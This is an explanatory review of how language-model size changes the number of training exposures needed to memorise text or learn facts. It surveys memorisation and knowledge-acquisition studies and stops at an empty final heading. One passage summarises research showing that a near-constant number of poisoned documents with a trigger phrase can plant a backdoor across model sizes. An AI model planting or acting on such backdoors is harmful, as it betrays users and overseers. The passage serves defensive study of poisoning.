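# How model size changes the number of exposures a language model needs to learn from text

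## What is an exposure, and when has a model learned a text?

After a large language model has trained on a document once, people can usually retrieve little of the content from it. The model may need several passes over a passage before it can recite it, and several statements of a fact before it can answer a question about it. Researchers study how the number of exposures needed depends on model size under names such as memorisation, knowledge acquisition and sample efficiency. The answer matters to companies that want to teach a model something new, and to anyone who wants to keep a model from reproducing private data or copyrighted prose. It also matters for choosing training methods, because most controlled experiments use small models, and a recipe that works on them may call for far more repetition or rewording than a very large model needs.

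Results in this area are hard to compare because papers differ in how they count exposures, how they test whether a model has learned a text, and how they define a larger model.

### How a language model trains

Given a stretch of text, a language model assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. Its behaviour depends on its parameters, or weights, which are adjustable numbers. A modern model has billions of them. *Speech and Language Processing*, a standard textbook by Jurafsky and Martin (2026), describes how these weights are trained. At each position in a training text, the program takes the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually comes next. This is the loss, or prediction error. The loss is about 4.6 if the model gave that token a 1% chance, and about 0.7 if it gave it a 50% chance. An algorithm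 called gradient descent then shifts all the weights slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. The learning rate sets the size of the shift.

Training programs average the loss over a batch of sequences and update the weights once per batch. Each update is one training step. A passage therefore has a much larger share in the update when the batch has 128 sequences than when it has 2,048. Chang, Park and colleagues (2024) compared these two batch sizes in *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?*

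An epoch is one full pass over a set of training texts. If every batch has five places for documents from a special collection, an epoch takes 100 steps for a collection of 500 documents and 1,000 steps for a collection of 5,000. The smaller collection is therefore repeated ten times as often in a run of the same length, even though nobody chose a number of repeats. Kirchenbauer, Mongkolsupawan and colleagues (2025) trained this way in *FictionalQA*, with invented documents making up 5% of each batch on average.

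Pretraining, the first and longest stage, trains a model to predict the next word in an enormous general collection of text, mostly from the web. Continued pretraining applies the same task to new documents, often from a single field. Fine-tuning is a looser term for later, shorter training on something narrower. In the textbook sense, it means training on instructions paired with good responses, which begins to turn a text predictor into a chat assistant. Many developers now add a stage called midtraining between pretraining and the assistant training. Liu, Neubig and Xiong (2025) found no standard definition of midtraining, so in *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* they defined it as training that keeps some general text in the mixture, with continued pretraining as the limiting case that keeps none. The boundaries between these stages are not sharp, since much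 of this training is the same next-word prediction with different accompanying text and different settings. Because of those differences, an exposure in fine-tuning may not have the same effect as one in pretraining.

An exposure is one occasion during training when a weight update uses a given text, or any text that states a given fact. Pasting a document into a prompt is not an exposure, because the model can use the document while it is in the prompt but its weights don't change.

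### Three ways to count

Suppose a botanist named Ilse Maarten founded the Kelvane seed bank in 1962 (both names are invented). Three websites carry a local newspaper's article about the founding word for word, and four other pages retell it. Two of the four are paraphrases, which change the wording but keep the content and point of view. The other two are auxiliary views, which recast the material in another form, here a textbook passage and a question-and-answer page. Ten more documents on other subjects mention that Maarten founded the seed bank in 1962. A developer trains a model on all of this for two epochs.

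The article has had six exposures if we count passes over the same wording, because training went through each of the three copies twice. It has had fourteen if we count by content, because the four retellings add eight. The fact itself has had thirty-four, because the passing mentions add another twenty.

The right count depends on what the model is asked to do. For reciting the article, six is the natural count, since a paraphrase gives little practice at the original's exact words. For naming the founder of the seed bank, thirty-four is probably more accurate. Two papers could therefore correctly report these different counts for the same model after the same training.

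Experimenters who control the training can count repeats of a passage separately from restatements of its content. Chang and colleagues wrote passages about fictional entities and inserted each one into pretraining ten times verbatim, ten times in paraphrase, or once. Kirchenbauer and colleagues described invented events in news articles, social media feeds, encyclopedia entries, corporate documents and blog posts, so they could hold out one style for testing.

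With a real corpus nobody knows the third count exactly, so researchers use proxies. *From Data to Knowledge* (Christoph, Ploner and colleagues, 2025) counts a mention wherever the two names in a fact, or their aliases, share a sentence. This rule would count "Maarten's nephew burgled the Kelvane seed bank", which doesn't mention the founding, and miss "She founded it in 1962". Other studies, as *LMEnt* (2025) notes, use the number of relevant documents or the frequency of short word sequences. *Why Pretraining Fails to Share Cross-Lingual Knowledge* (2026) suggests that counting by entity inflates the totals, because a text can name the entity and leave out the fact, and that this may be why learning looks slow in natural corpora. Ignoring epochs makes the count too low. A search of the Maarten corpus finds seventeen documents, but the model had thirty-four exposures because it trained for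 two epochs.

These counting errors affect absolute numbers more than comparisons between model sizes. If a small and a large model train on the same corpus for the same number of epochs, the count is equally wrong for both. A crude proxy can therefore be good enough to show that the larger model needs fewer mentions, but too inaccurate to show that it needs forty.

### A ladder of tests

Saying that a model has learned the Maarten article could mean at least six things.

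| Test | What passing would look like |
|---|---|
| Lower prediction error | The model gives the article's actual words a higher probability than it did before |
| Recognition | Offered four names, it picks Maarten as the founder |
| Verbatim memorisation | Given the opening of the article, it produces the rest word for word |
| Usable recall | Asked who set up Kelvane's seed bank, with no options, it answers Maarten |
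| Inference | Another document gives Maarten's birthplace as Ghent; asked where the seed bank's founder was born, it answers Ghent |
| Acting on a description | A document says the seed bank's chatbot answers in rhyme; prompted as that chatbot, the model rhymes |

Prediction error is the most sensitive of these measures. Chang and colleagues tracked the log probability of a short target phrase step by step, which let them detect the effect of a single exposure long before the model would have produced the phrase unprompted. But the loss on a news article also falls when a model gets better at news prose in general. One remedy is counterfactual memorisation, which compares the loss of a model trained on the text with that of a model trained on the same data without it. Retraining for every omitted text takes too much compute, so researchers leave out whole subsets at a time, as Xiong, Zhao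 and colleagues (2025) explain in *The Landscape of Memorization in LLMs*.

Recognition scores need correcting for chance, since guessing among four options succeeds a quarter of the time. Christoph and colleagues test recognition without asking a question. They turn each option into a statement and check which statement the model assigns the highest probability.

The usual test for verbatim memorisation prompts a model with the beginning of a training text and checks whether it produces the rest. Kirchenbauer and colleagues require the last 50 tokens to match exactly, while looser definitions accept a near match. Short endings are less reliable evidence because a good model can guess them. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (2026) therefore argues for a baseline of text from outside the training set. It reports that one open model, OLMo 2 32B, reproduced ten-token endings from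 such text about a quarter as often as endings from its training data.

Definitions differ most on usable recall. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, say that a model knows a fact only if it passes four questions, two phrasings in each direction (who founded the seed bank, and what did Maarten found). They sample eight answers to each question, and more than half of the gradable ones must be right. *LMEnt* counts a fact as learned if the model gets at least one question about it right. Given the same questions, the same model will count as having learned more facts under the lenient rule, and so as needing fewer exposures.

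The top two rungs are forms of out-of-context reasoning. *Out-of-Context Reasoning in LLMs* (Evans, 2026) defines this as reaching a conclusion that requires non-trivial reasoning without that reasoning appearing in the context. Evans's example is the question of who won the Nobel Prize in literature in the year Taylor Swift was born, which the model is told to answer immediately. Letting the model write out the intermediate step makes the test different and easier. Chang and colleagues use a milder form, in which the model has to combine sentences from a single passage.

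To act on a description, a model has to turn a statement into behaviour. *Taken out of context* (Berglund, Stickland and colleagues, 2023) tested this by fine-tuning models on descriptions of fictitious chatbots. In such a test, the prompt must not repeat the description, because the model could then follow it as an instruction. The training set must also contain no examples of the target behaviour, because the model could copy them.

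"Ladder" is a convenient but slightly misleading word, because verbatim memorisation doesn't fit the order. Models often learn a fact without being able to recite any document that contains it. The other levels follow the order more closely, and a model can reach one without reaching the next. Calderon and colleagues found that GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro could supply nearly every fact when given the Wikipedia text leading up to it, but fell short of the four-question standard on a quarter to a third of the facts when they had to answer without reasoning first.

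### Exposures needed

For a given test and pass mark, such as success on half of the texts, the number of exposures a model of a given size needs is the smallest number per text at which it reaches that mark. The learning rate, batch size and surrounding data must be the same for every size.

A higher learning rate makes each exposure move the weights further, and a larger batch dilutes each exposure's effect. The surrounding data can change the kind of learning that happens. When Kirchenbauer and colleagues filled half or all of each batch with their invented documents, the model recited them without any visible period of generalisation, so the researchers settled on 5% of each batch. Experiments also need to control the delay between exposure and test, because models start to forget a passage once training moves on to other text. Xiong and colleagues call the influence of training settings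 on memorisation poorly understood, so correcting for mismatched settings afterwards is guesswork.

Few facts flip cleanly from unknown to known. A model can answer correctly at one point in training and wrongly later on. Christoph and colleagues therefore drop the single threshold and fit a curve for the probability of a correct answer after x mentions:

F(x) = 1 − (L₀ + x₀ / (1 + x)^α)

Here L₀ is an error rate that no amount of repetition removes, x₀ sets the starting point, and α, which differs from model to model, sets how fast accuracy climbs. The curve gives the number of exposures a model needs to reach a given accuracy. With L₀ = 0 and x₀ = 1 (round values for illustration), a model with α = 0.5 reaches 50% after 3 mentions, while one with half that α needs 15, five times as many. Experiments that fix the number of exposures and compare scores, as Chang and colleagues did with ten,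 can show which model gained more, but without the curve they can't show how many fewer exposures the larger one needed.

### What "larger" can mean

Model size here means the number of parameters. That number is ambiguous for a mixture-of-experts model, which splits part of the network into separate blocks ("experts") and routes each token through only a few of them. Mixtral 8x7B, for example, has 47 billion parameters in total, but only 13 billion are active for any one token (*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI*, 2026). The relevant figure seems to depend on the test. *Optimal Sparsity of Mixture-of-Experts Language Models for Reasoning Tasks* (Nakamura, Ishikawa and colleagues, 2025) found that scores on memory-heavy benchmarks rose with total parameters, while mathematical reasoning also depended on active parameters and on the amount of text per parameter. A trend in recall against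 total size could easily fail to hold for tests of inference.

The amount of training text is another kind of scale. The amount that makes best use of a fixed computing budget is roughly 20 tokens per parameter, according to *Pre-training LLM without Learning Rate Decay Enhances Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026), and recent production systems train on hundreds or thousands. Two models of equal size can thus differ a hundredfold in how much text they trained on. When researchers compare models of different sizes, they can hold constant either the total text or the text per parameter, but not both. The five models in *Neurograf v1* (2026), a Romanian-first family, all trained on the same amount of text, or about 791 tokens per parameter for the smallest and 22 for the largest.

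People also call a model "bigger" when they mean more capable, but parameter count has become a less reliable guide to capability. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) cites an estimate that capability per parameter doubles about every three and a half months. Li also tested 100 open models on obscure facts and found no detectable rise over time in how much a given number of parameters can hold. So a small model from 2026 may reason better than a large one from 2023 and still store fewer facts.

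Developers rarely publish parameter counts for frontier models, the most capable of their day, so outsiders mostly have to go by capability. In Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), Amazon, Google, Midjourney, Mistral, OpenAI and xAI scored zero in the category that includes model size. Li estimates the undisclosed sizes from how many obscure facts a model gets right, with a 90% interval of about threefold in either direction. These estimates are useful for ranking models, but they can't show how size affects the learning of facts, because they already assume that relationship.

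## Do larger models memorise text after fewer repetitions?

In nearly every experiment that compares model sizes, the larger model can recite a text after fewer exposures. The size of the difference is much less certain. It varies with how strict the test is, and the most striking result, a sharp increase in recitation between 13 and 70 billion parameters, comes from an experiment whose design could have exaggerated it.

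### The first measurements

In *Memorization Without Overfitting*, Tirumala, Markosyan and colleagues (2022) trained models of six sizes, from 125 million to 13 billion parameters, for many passes over WikiText-103, a collection of about 103 million tokens. They tracked how often each model's top guess for the next token was right. They defined T(N, τ) as the fewest passes a model with N parameters needs to guess at least a fraction τ of the training tokens correctly. For example, T(N, 0.9) is the fewest passes it needs to get at least 90% right.

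T(N, 0.9) fell with every increase in model size. Size helped more when the threshold τ was higher. Every model reached a τ of 0.4 within the first few passes, and the curve grew steeper as τ rose towards 0.95. On a second corpus of 39 billion tokens, too large for repeated passes, the larger models also reached a given score after fewer weight updates.

The training settings differed between model sizes, but the learning rate doesn't explain the trend. The 13-billion-parameter model trained at a sixth of the smallest model's learning rate, which should have slowed it down, and larger models still memorised faster when the researchers used the same rate for every size. The largest models also used batches four times as big, so they made only about 50 updates per pass, compared with about 200 for the smallest, and still needed fewer passes.

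T(N, τ) doesn't measure whether a model can recite a passage, though. A model that gets each token right 90% of the time would get 50 in a row right only about 0.5% of the time, if its mistakes were independent. Tirumala and colleagues found that runs of correct guesses stayed much shorter than the average passage of 430 tokens, even late in training. The score also includes tokens that any competent model would guess correctly without having seen the text, and larger models are better at guessing.

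Masked language models, which fill in blanked-out words using the text on both sides, were an exception. On WikiText-103, the smaller ones led until the score reached 60% to 70%, when the larger ones overtook them. The reversal didn't appear on the larger corpus. Most chat models predict the next token, so the exception has little direct bearing on them, but it suggests that the benefit of size depends on the training task.

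Larger models also seemed to forget less. The researchers inserted a batch of new text into training once and then went back to the usual data. Accuracy on that batch dropped quickly, then levelled off at what they called the forgetting baseline, which was higher in larger models. Some of that difference may again be better guessing, because a larger model would predict more of the batch correctly even if it retained nothing. Reduced interference between texts is another possible explanation, which *Why Larger Models Learn More* (2026) examines. Showing the batch several times before going back to the usual data raised the baseline by roughly a percentage point, while spacing the repeats out made almost no difference.

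### Recitation and guessing

Carlini, Lee and colleagues (2022) tested recitation directly in *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models*. They used GPT-Neo, a family of four models with 125 million to 6 billion parameters, all trained on the Pile, a public corpus. They drew sequences that occur between two and about 900 times in the Pile, prompted each model with all but the last 50 tokens of each sequence, and checked whether it produced those 50 exactly.

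The share of sequences recited rose in a nearly straight line with the logarithm of three quantities:

- the number of parameters, with each tenfold increase adding 19 percentage points
- the number of copies in the training data
- the length of the prompt, with the 6-billion-parameter model reciting 33% of sequences after 50 tokens of prompt and 65% after 450

The percentages are high because the researchers oversampled heavily duplicated text. When they drew long sequences at random, the largest model reproduced 7% of them and the smallest 4%.

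Better guessing can't explain why larger models complete more sequences. Carlini and colleagues tested this by giving the same prompts to GPT-2 models, which are similar in size to the GPT-Neo models but were trained on different web text. GPT-2 completed about 6% of the sequences, against 40% for the GPT-Neo model of comparable size, and larger GPT-2 models did no better than smaller ones. Most of those GPT-2 completed were number sequences, stock phrases and repeated tokens.

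The GPT-2 control may still miss some completions that don't depend on exact copies. In *Train Once, Answer All* (2025), researchers took 1,000 sequences that a 1-billion-parameter model could complete, removed every verbatim copy from the training data and trained a new model. It still completed a significant fraction of them. Many completions of this kind are software licences, which exist in countless near-identical versions. GPT-2 was trained on a different corpus and may have seen fewer of those versions, so the control could understate how much of GPT-Neo's score came from near copies.

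Model size and the number of copies both raise the score logarithmically, so we could use Carlini's figure for size to work out how many fewer copies a larger model needs if we also knew how much the score rises with copies. Suppose that ten times as many copies added 19 points, the same as a tenfold increase in model size. A model ten times larger would then need a tenth as many copies to reach the same score. If ten times as many copies added 38 points, the larger model would need about a third as many. These figures for copies are illustrative, and the calculation assumes that the two effects simply add up.

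Recitation rises with model size far more consistently within a family of models than between families. It also rose with size in the OPT family, yet the OPT model with 66 billion parameters recited less of the Pile than the smallest GPT-Neo model. OPT's training data only partly overlapped with the Pile, and its developers had removed duplicates, so Carlini and colleagues couldn't tell whether careful curation or a slight difference in data explained the gap. *A Comparative Analysis of LLM Memorization at Statistical and Internal Levels* (2026) reports a similar near-logarithmic rise with size, and adds that a more capable model doesn't necessarily memorise a larger share of its training data.

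### Three exposures, quickly overwritten

The number of copies of a text in a public corpus is an imperfect measure of how often a model saw it. Orhan (2023), in *Recognition, recall, and retention of few-shot memories in large language models*, controlled the number of exposures instead. Orhan trained 19 pretrained models, with between 125 million and 13 billion parameters, on 600 sentences from blog posts too recent to be in their original training data. To test a model, Orhan gave it the first half of a sentence and asked for the second half.

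After one exposure, no model came close to perfect recall. After two, the best models, mostly the larger ones, did very well. After three, most models recalled the sentences almost perfectly. Larger size therefore reduced the number of exposures needed from three to about two.

Orhan's test was much easier than the one Carlini and colleagues used, which may explain why three exposures were enough. Carlini and colleagues found that models rarely reproduce text with only a few copies in the corpus, so three is surprisingly low. Orhan tested single sentences straight after training, and had searched for the learning rate and batch size that gave the best memory, in about 20,000 runs altogether.

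When Orhan then trained a model with 6 billion parameters on news text, its recall of the sentences dropped steeply over the first ten or so updates and then declined slowly. Some recall remained even after 100,000 updates, whereas recall of random strings was gone after about ten. Orhan ran this part at only one model size, so we can't use it to confirm that larger models forget more slowly.

### From 1 billion to 405 billion parameters

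Singh, Singhania and colleagues (2025) studied the widest range of model sizes in *Democratizing AI*, a paper mainly about software for training very large models on supercomputers. They further trained seven existing models: TinyLlama with 1 billion parameters, Llama 2 with 7, 13 and 70 billion, and Llama 3.1 with 8, 70 and 405 billion.

The researchers randomly divided long English Wikipedia pages into four groups of 200. The models trained on the first group once, the second four times and the third six times. They had no further training on the fourth group, which served as a control. Each run began with 50 steps on other Wikipedia pages, and the target pages came in the next 50 steps. The researchers then prompted the model with the beginning of each page and counted the page as memorised if the model wrote the last 50 tokens exactly.

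| Model | Result |
|---|---|
| 1 to 13 billion parameters | Under 1% of pages after up to six passes |
| Llama 2, 70 billion | 47% after six passes |
| Llama 3.1, 70 billion | 67% after six passes |
| Llama 3.1, 405 billion | Over 10% of the control pages before the experiment began; slower to memorise new pages than the 70-billion models |

The 70-billion-parameter models also memorised about 5% of pages after a single pass. Singh and colleagues called this "catastrophic memorization" and suggested that it starts above a certain size. If they are right, removing duplicates from the training data would no longer protect private or copyrighted text in the largest models.

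### Is there a threshold?

The difference between the 13-billion- and 70-billion-parameter models is much too large to be chance, even with only five runs for each of the smaller models and three for each 70-billion model. Mixing model families doesn't explain it either, because the jump appears within both Llama 2 and Llama 3.1. Family does affect the exact numbers, since two 70-billion models differed by 20 percentage points.

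The learning rate is a more serious problem. Every model used the same schedule, with a peak of 0.0003, although developers usually lower the rate as models grow. In the published recipes that Tirumala and colleagues followed, 0.0003 was the rate for a model with 355 million parameters, and the rate for the 13-billion-parameter model was a third of that. The shared rate could therefore have made the 70-billion-parameter models' weights change unusually much per exposure.

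Singh and colleagues attribute the slow progress of the 405-billion-parameter model to unsuitable settings. That is plausible, but settings that can make this model look slower than the 70-billion one can also distort the comparison between the 13-billion and 70-billion models. The 405-billion result also comes from a single run, so it is weak evidence that memorisation slows down again at the largest sizes. A fairer test would tune the learning rate separately for each model, as Orhan did.

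Earlier exposure to the pages further complicates the count. Llama 3.1's original training data included Wikipedia, and the control group shows that the 405-billion-parameter model could already recite some of it. The other models recited almost none of the control pages, but a model can partly learn a page without being able to recite it. The models may therefore have learned much of the text before the six passes, and the larger ones had probably learned more of it. Invented texts avoid this problem. Kirchenbauer and colleagues found that their models could complete almost none of the fictional documents before training on them, and still could not complete the ones held out of training.

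The test itself can also turn a gradual improvement into a leap, because a single wrong token out of 50 counts as failure. If the model were equally likely to get each token right, independently of the others, the scores would correspond roughly to these accuracies:

| Accuracy on each token | Share of 50-token endings recited exactly |
|---|---|
| 90% | 0.5% |
| 94% | 5% |
| 98.5% | 47% |
| 99.2% | 67% |

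On this calculation, the smaller models could have been at 90% while the 70-billion-parameter models were at 98.5% or a little more. Real errors aren't independent, but the general point still holds. After looking at how often the correct token was the model's top prediction, *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models* (2026) also questions whether a strict exact-match test over 32 tokens gives a robust definition of memorisation.

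Single-exposure memorisation doesn't require an enormous model. Nguyen, Norman and Reddy (2026), in *Meta-memorization and memorization scaling laws in transformers*, trained small networks on random strings of 100 zeros and ones. Larger networks needed fewer presentations, even though random strings have no pattern that would let them guess better. After training on one set of strings, a network with only 57 million parameters could memorise some strings from a fresh set after seeing them once. This counts against a fixed size below which one-pass memorisation is impossible, but a 100-bit string is much less to learn than a page of prose, so it doesn't mean that a small model could memorise Wikipedia in one pass. Nguyen and colleagues also ran into the learning-rate problem, as they used one rate throughout and their largest networks failed to converge.

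Singh and colleagues found that, under their settings, a 70-billion-parameter model could recite many pages after six passes, but a 13-billion-parameter model could not. They tested no sizes in between and no more than six passes, so it is unclear whether the change between the two sizes is sudden or steep but continuous.

Their counts are also hard to apply to ordinary pretraining. If each page filled one sequence, the target pages made up about a third of the sequences in the final 50 steps, compared with the 5% that Kirchenbauer and colleagues chose. Each page in the six-pass group appeared about every eight steps, and the models were tested right after those 50 steps, so they had little time to forget.

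### Experiments that fix the number of repetitions

Other researchers have trained models from scratch and planted texts in the training data a known number of times. Their models are smaller than Singh's largest, but the researchers controlled the number of exposures much better.

In *Positional Fragility in LLMs*, Xu, Solergibert i Llaquet and colleagues (2025) trained models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters on the same 83 billion tokens. These included 8,192-token passages from public-domain books, in groups of 500, which appeared between 1 and 128 times. The researchers prompted each model with the first 50 tokens of a passage and measured how much of the rest it reproduced without error. The table gives the longest perfect continuation, with the number of passages that reached it in brackets.

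| Exposures | 1 billion | 3 billion | 8 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | none | none | 50 tokens (2) |
| 16 | 50 tokens (1) | 500 tokens (4) | 5,000 tokens (2) |
| 32 | 3,000 tokens (1) | 7,000 tokens (1) | 8,000 tokens (46) |
| 64 | 5,000 tokens (1) | 7,000 tokens (3) | 8,000 tokens (131) |
| 128 | 7,000 tokens (1) | 8,000 tokens (3) | 8,000 tokens (248) |

After eight exposures, Xu's 8-billion-parameter model reproduced 50 tokens of only two passages in 500. Similarly, Singh and colleagues' 8-billion-parameter model reproduced under 1% of pages after six passes. But after 128 exposures, Xu's model reproduced about half of the passages almost in full. An 8-billion-parameter model can therefore memorise long texts, though it needs more passes than Singh and colleagues used.

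The same experiment gives a rough estimate of how many fewer exposures a larger model needs. On a looser measure, which scores the overlap between the model's continuation and the original from 0 to 1, the 8-billion-parameter model reached 0.89 after 64 exposures, while the 1-billion-parameter model reached only 0.74 after 128. Unrelated texts score about 0.18. The larger model therefore needed fewer than half as many exposures to match the smaller one. The difference was more than fourfold for perfect continuations of 8,000 tokens: the larger model produced 46 after 32 exposures, and the smaller one produced none after 128. This agrees with Tirumala's finding that size helps most when the threshold for memorisation is high.

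The larger model's advantage depends on where in the passage the prompt starts. All these figures come from prompts that start at the beginning. When the prompt started 64 or 128 tokens further in, recitation dropped sharply and the 3-billion model did slightly better than the 8-billion one. Xu and colleagues also trained models on passages whose first 4,000 tokens they had replaced with unrelated text. Neither the 1-billion nor the 8-billion model could then recite the remainder, even after 128 exposures. Yet the 8-billion model predicted it far better. Its predictions were spread over about 4 plausible tokens at each step on average, compared with 16 for the 1-billion model. The larger model had therefore learned more from the repetitions, but the recitation test did not detect any of the difference.

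Larger batches also led to more recitation of frequently repeated passages in Xu's 1-billion-parameter models, although one would expect a larger batch to dilute each exposure. Tirumala's largest models had the largest batches, so part of their advantage may have come from batch size.

How a model trains on a text can matter as much as its size. In *Memorization Dynamics of Fill-in-the-Middle Pretraining*, von Arx and Dieudonné (2026) trained two 3-billion-parameter models on book excerpts repeated up to 128 times. One model read the excerpts from left to right. The other trained in a format, also used for DeepSeek-V3, that moves a section from the middle of a document to the end, so the model sees the text on both sides of the section before the section itself. Each repeat was cut in a different place. This second model recited very little at low repetition counts, but at 128 repetitions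 it overtook the left-to-right model on 32-token continuations. Repetition did not guarantee that either model would recite a text, and the left-to-right model could recite only about 1% of the stretches tested.

A developer can also suppress recitation almost completely. The goldfish loss leaves some tokens out of the prediction error, so the model isn't trained to predict them and has to guess them when reciting a passage. When Singh and colleagues repeated their experiment with this method, recitation fell to around the level of the control pages. *Apertus* (2025) used it throughout pretraining for a family of open models with 8 and 70 billion parameters. Neither size recited the planted book passages, even after 128 exposures, so a model with 70 billion parameters does not necessarily memorise text it sees repeatedly.

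### More parameters, more data

Developers who build larger models usually train them on more text as well, which can work against memorisation. In *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) separated the two effects by training models with 1 and 8 billion parameters on either 100 or 500 billion tokens. They planted book passages, biographies and test questions in the data, assigning each text at random to appear 0, 1, 4, 16, 64 or 256 times. The planted material made up less than 0.1% of the training text, well below the levels at which repetition can damage a model.

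At the same number of copies, the 8-billion-parameter model memorised more than the 1-billion-parameter model on every task, and its memorisation became measurable after fewer copies. This is strong evidence because the number of copies of each text was assigned randomly, so the texts shown 64 times were no easier to memorise on average than the texts shown once. But when Wei and colleagues trained the larger model on five times as much text, the same number of copies had less effect on nearly all tasks.

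Memorisation also depended on when the planted texts appeared in training. A 1-billion-parameter model trained on them only in the first quarter had forgotten them by the end, while one trained on them only in the last quarter memorised more than a model trained on them throughout.

For the same model, the number of copies needed to detect memorisation differed fourfold between tests. With Wikipedia passages, the prediction error of the 8-billion-parameter model trained on 100 billion tokens gave clear evidence of memorisation at 4 copies, but exact recitation gave none until 16.

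*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) studied poisoned documents, which an attacker plants in training data so that a model misbehaves when its input contains a certain trigger phrase. About the same number of poisoned documents was enough at every model size tested, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters. This seems to contradict the other findings, because if larger models learn from fewer exposures, the largest should have needed fewer documents. The opposing effects of size and data help explain the result.

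But Souly and colleagues increased the clean training text in proportion to model size, so the largest model trained on more than 20 times as much of it as the smallest. The poisoned documents made up a far smaller fraction of the largest model's training text, yet they worked just as well. A larger model may therefore learn more from each poisoned document, while the extra clean text roughly cancels the gain. Souly and colleagues consider this possible if clean text weakens the attack at least slightly.

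Their own results suggest that diluting the poisoned documents with more clean text weakens the attack only a little. When they halved or doubled the clean text for their two smaller model sizes, the attack worked about equally well. If dilution has little effect, the larger models needed little advantage to offset their extra clean text, and the benefit of size in this experiment was probably small too. But they tried only a few different numbers of poisoned documents, so they could have missed a moderate difference between sizes. A simple response to a trigger may also be so easy to learn that small models are at little disadvantage, much as all of Tirumala's models reached the 40% mark within a few passes. Measuring the effect of size alone would require training every model on the same amount of clean text and varying the number of poisoned documents in finer steps.

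## Do larger models learn facts from fewer mentions?

Larger models also seem to learn facts from fewer mentions, and the advantage is clearest for facts that are rare in the training text. The evidence is less direct than for recitation, because researchers can only estimate how often a fact appears in a real corpus. The experiments that control the number of exposures use models with at most 7 billion parameters.

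### Counting mentions in web text

*Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge* (Kandpal, Deng and colleagues, 2022) was an early attempt to count mentions on a large scale. The researchers took trivia questions from two standard collections and searched 2.1 terabytes of training text for documents that could have taught a model the answers. They counted documents that mentioned both the main entity in the question and the answer. For a question about the city where Dante was born, they counted every document that mentioned both Dante and Florence. They read 300 of the documents they had counted and found that a third contained enough information to answer the question, while another 27% contained some relevant information.

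They then tested BLOOM, a family of open models with 560 million to 176 billion parameters. The largest model correctly answered about 25% of questions with about ten relevant documents, and more than 55% of those with about 10,000. On questions with over 100,000 relevant documents, the largest model was more than four times as accurate as the smallest.

For questions with fewer than 100 relevant documents, BLOOM's accuracy rose almost linearly with the logarithm of model size. Kandpal and colleagues extrapolated this trend and estimated that a model would need more than 10¹⁸ parameters to match human accuracy, over five million times as many as the largest BLOOM model has. Their introduction gives a figure a thousand times smaller. Both figures are so far outside the data that they are best read as a sign of how slowly BLOOM improved on rare facts.

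Later work suggests that a straight line may be the wrong shape. Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable Confabulations*, asked 16 models with 1 to 405 billion parameters to list ten scholarly references on each of 24 topics. They checked the references against bibliographic databases and gave each one a score for accuracy. The scores followed an S-shaped curve:

quality = σ(α log₁₀ P + β log₁₀ S + γ)

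P is the number of parameters and S is the number of published works on the topic, which stands in for how often the training data covered it. The function σ converts any number into a score between 0 and 1, and the other symbols are fitted constants. Size and topic frequency together explained 60% of the variation in scores across all the models, and 74% to 94% within a single family. Scores on such a curve rise slowly at first and then faster. If the BLOOM models were still on the slow part, a straight line through their results would overestimate the size needed.

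The formula also implies that extra parameters can make up for fewer mentions. Near the middle of the curve, a tenfold increase in size raised the score by about 0.22 within the Llama family, while a tenfold increase in published works raised it by only 0.08. Taken literally, the formula means that a model ten times larger could do equally well on a topic with several hundred times fewer publications. But the number of publications on a topic doesn't measure how often a model sees each fact. Smith and colleagues point out that new papers on a topic mostly add new facts, so a literature can grow a hundredfold while a typical paper in it gets few extra mentions.

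### What these correlations can't show

Facts that appear often may also be easier to guess or to work out from related facts. Kandpal and colleagues considered whether the questions about rare facts were harder, and found that people did best on those questions. But the people had the relevant Wikipedia text in front of them, so their success shows only that the questions were clear. The answers could still be harder for a model to remember or guess than the answers to questions about common facts.

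A second experiment gives stronger evidence that mentions cause learning. Kandpal and colleagues trained a 4.8-billion-parameter model on a web corpus, then trained another after deleting every document relevant to a sample of questions. Accuracy dropped sharply on the questions that originally had many relevant documents. Because both models were the same size, the experiment can't show whether a larger model would have needed fewer documents.

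Larger models are better at guessing, which complicates comparisons between sizes here too. If a large model correctly answers a question that has five relevant documents in the training data and a small model doesn't, the large model may have learned more from those documents, or it may have guessed the most plausible answer.

The number of times a fact has appeared is also a poor predictor of whether a model will learn or forget it. *LMEnt* tested a 1-billion-parameter model every 20,000 steps during pretraining. Between tests, the model learned roughly 8% of the facts that had appeared in one to ten passages and forgot roughly 5% of those that had appeared in more than a thousand.

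### Two sizes, one corpus

Christoph and colleagues trained all their models on the same text, about five billion tokens of Wikipedia, so differences in training data can't explain their results. They trained four model designs at two sizes each, roughly 200 and 400 million parameters. The table shows how results changed from the smaller model to the larger one. The last column gives the number of mentions each model needed for 50% accuracy, estimated from the fitted curve described earlier.

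| Design | Parameters (millions) | Accuracy, under 1,024 mentions | Accuracy, 1,024 or more | Mentions for 50% accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 209 → 355 | 26.2% → 28.6% | 83.4% → 87.5% | 840 → 320 |
| Llama | 208 → 360 | 29.1% → 32.7% | 88.7% → 85.4% | 240 → 110 |
| xLSTM | 247 → 406 | 26.4% → 29.0% | 79.4% → 82.2% | 710 → 280 |
| Mamba2 | 172 → 432 | 26.8% → 30.5% | 82.2% → 81.4% | 660 → 210 |

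The larger model did better on the less common facts in all four designs. Results on the most common facts showed no consistent trend, and two of the larger models did slightly worse.

On these estimates, a model about twice as large needed between a third and a half as many mentions. The ratio depends on the target accuracy, though. To reach 30%, the smaller Llama model needed about eight mentions and the larger one about six. The estimates are also uncertain, because small errors in the fitted slope produce large errors in the number of mentions, and the curve assumes that all the models start from the same accuracy on facts absent from their training text. Model design mattered about as much as size, since the smaller Llama model got more of the less common facts right than the larger GPT-2 model.

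Scores on common facts may not stay similar over a wider range of model sizes. Christoph's models differed in size by a factor of about two and only had to recognise the right answer among several options. The BLOOM models differed in size by a factor of 300 and had to produce the answer, and the gap in their scores on common facts was large.

### Planting new facts during pretraining

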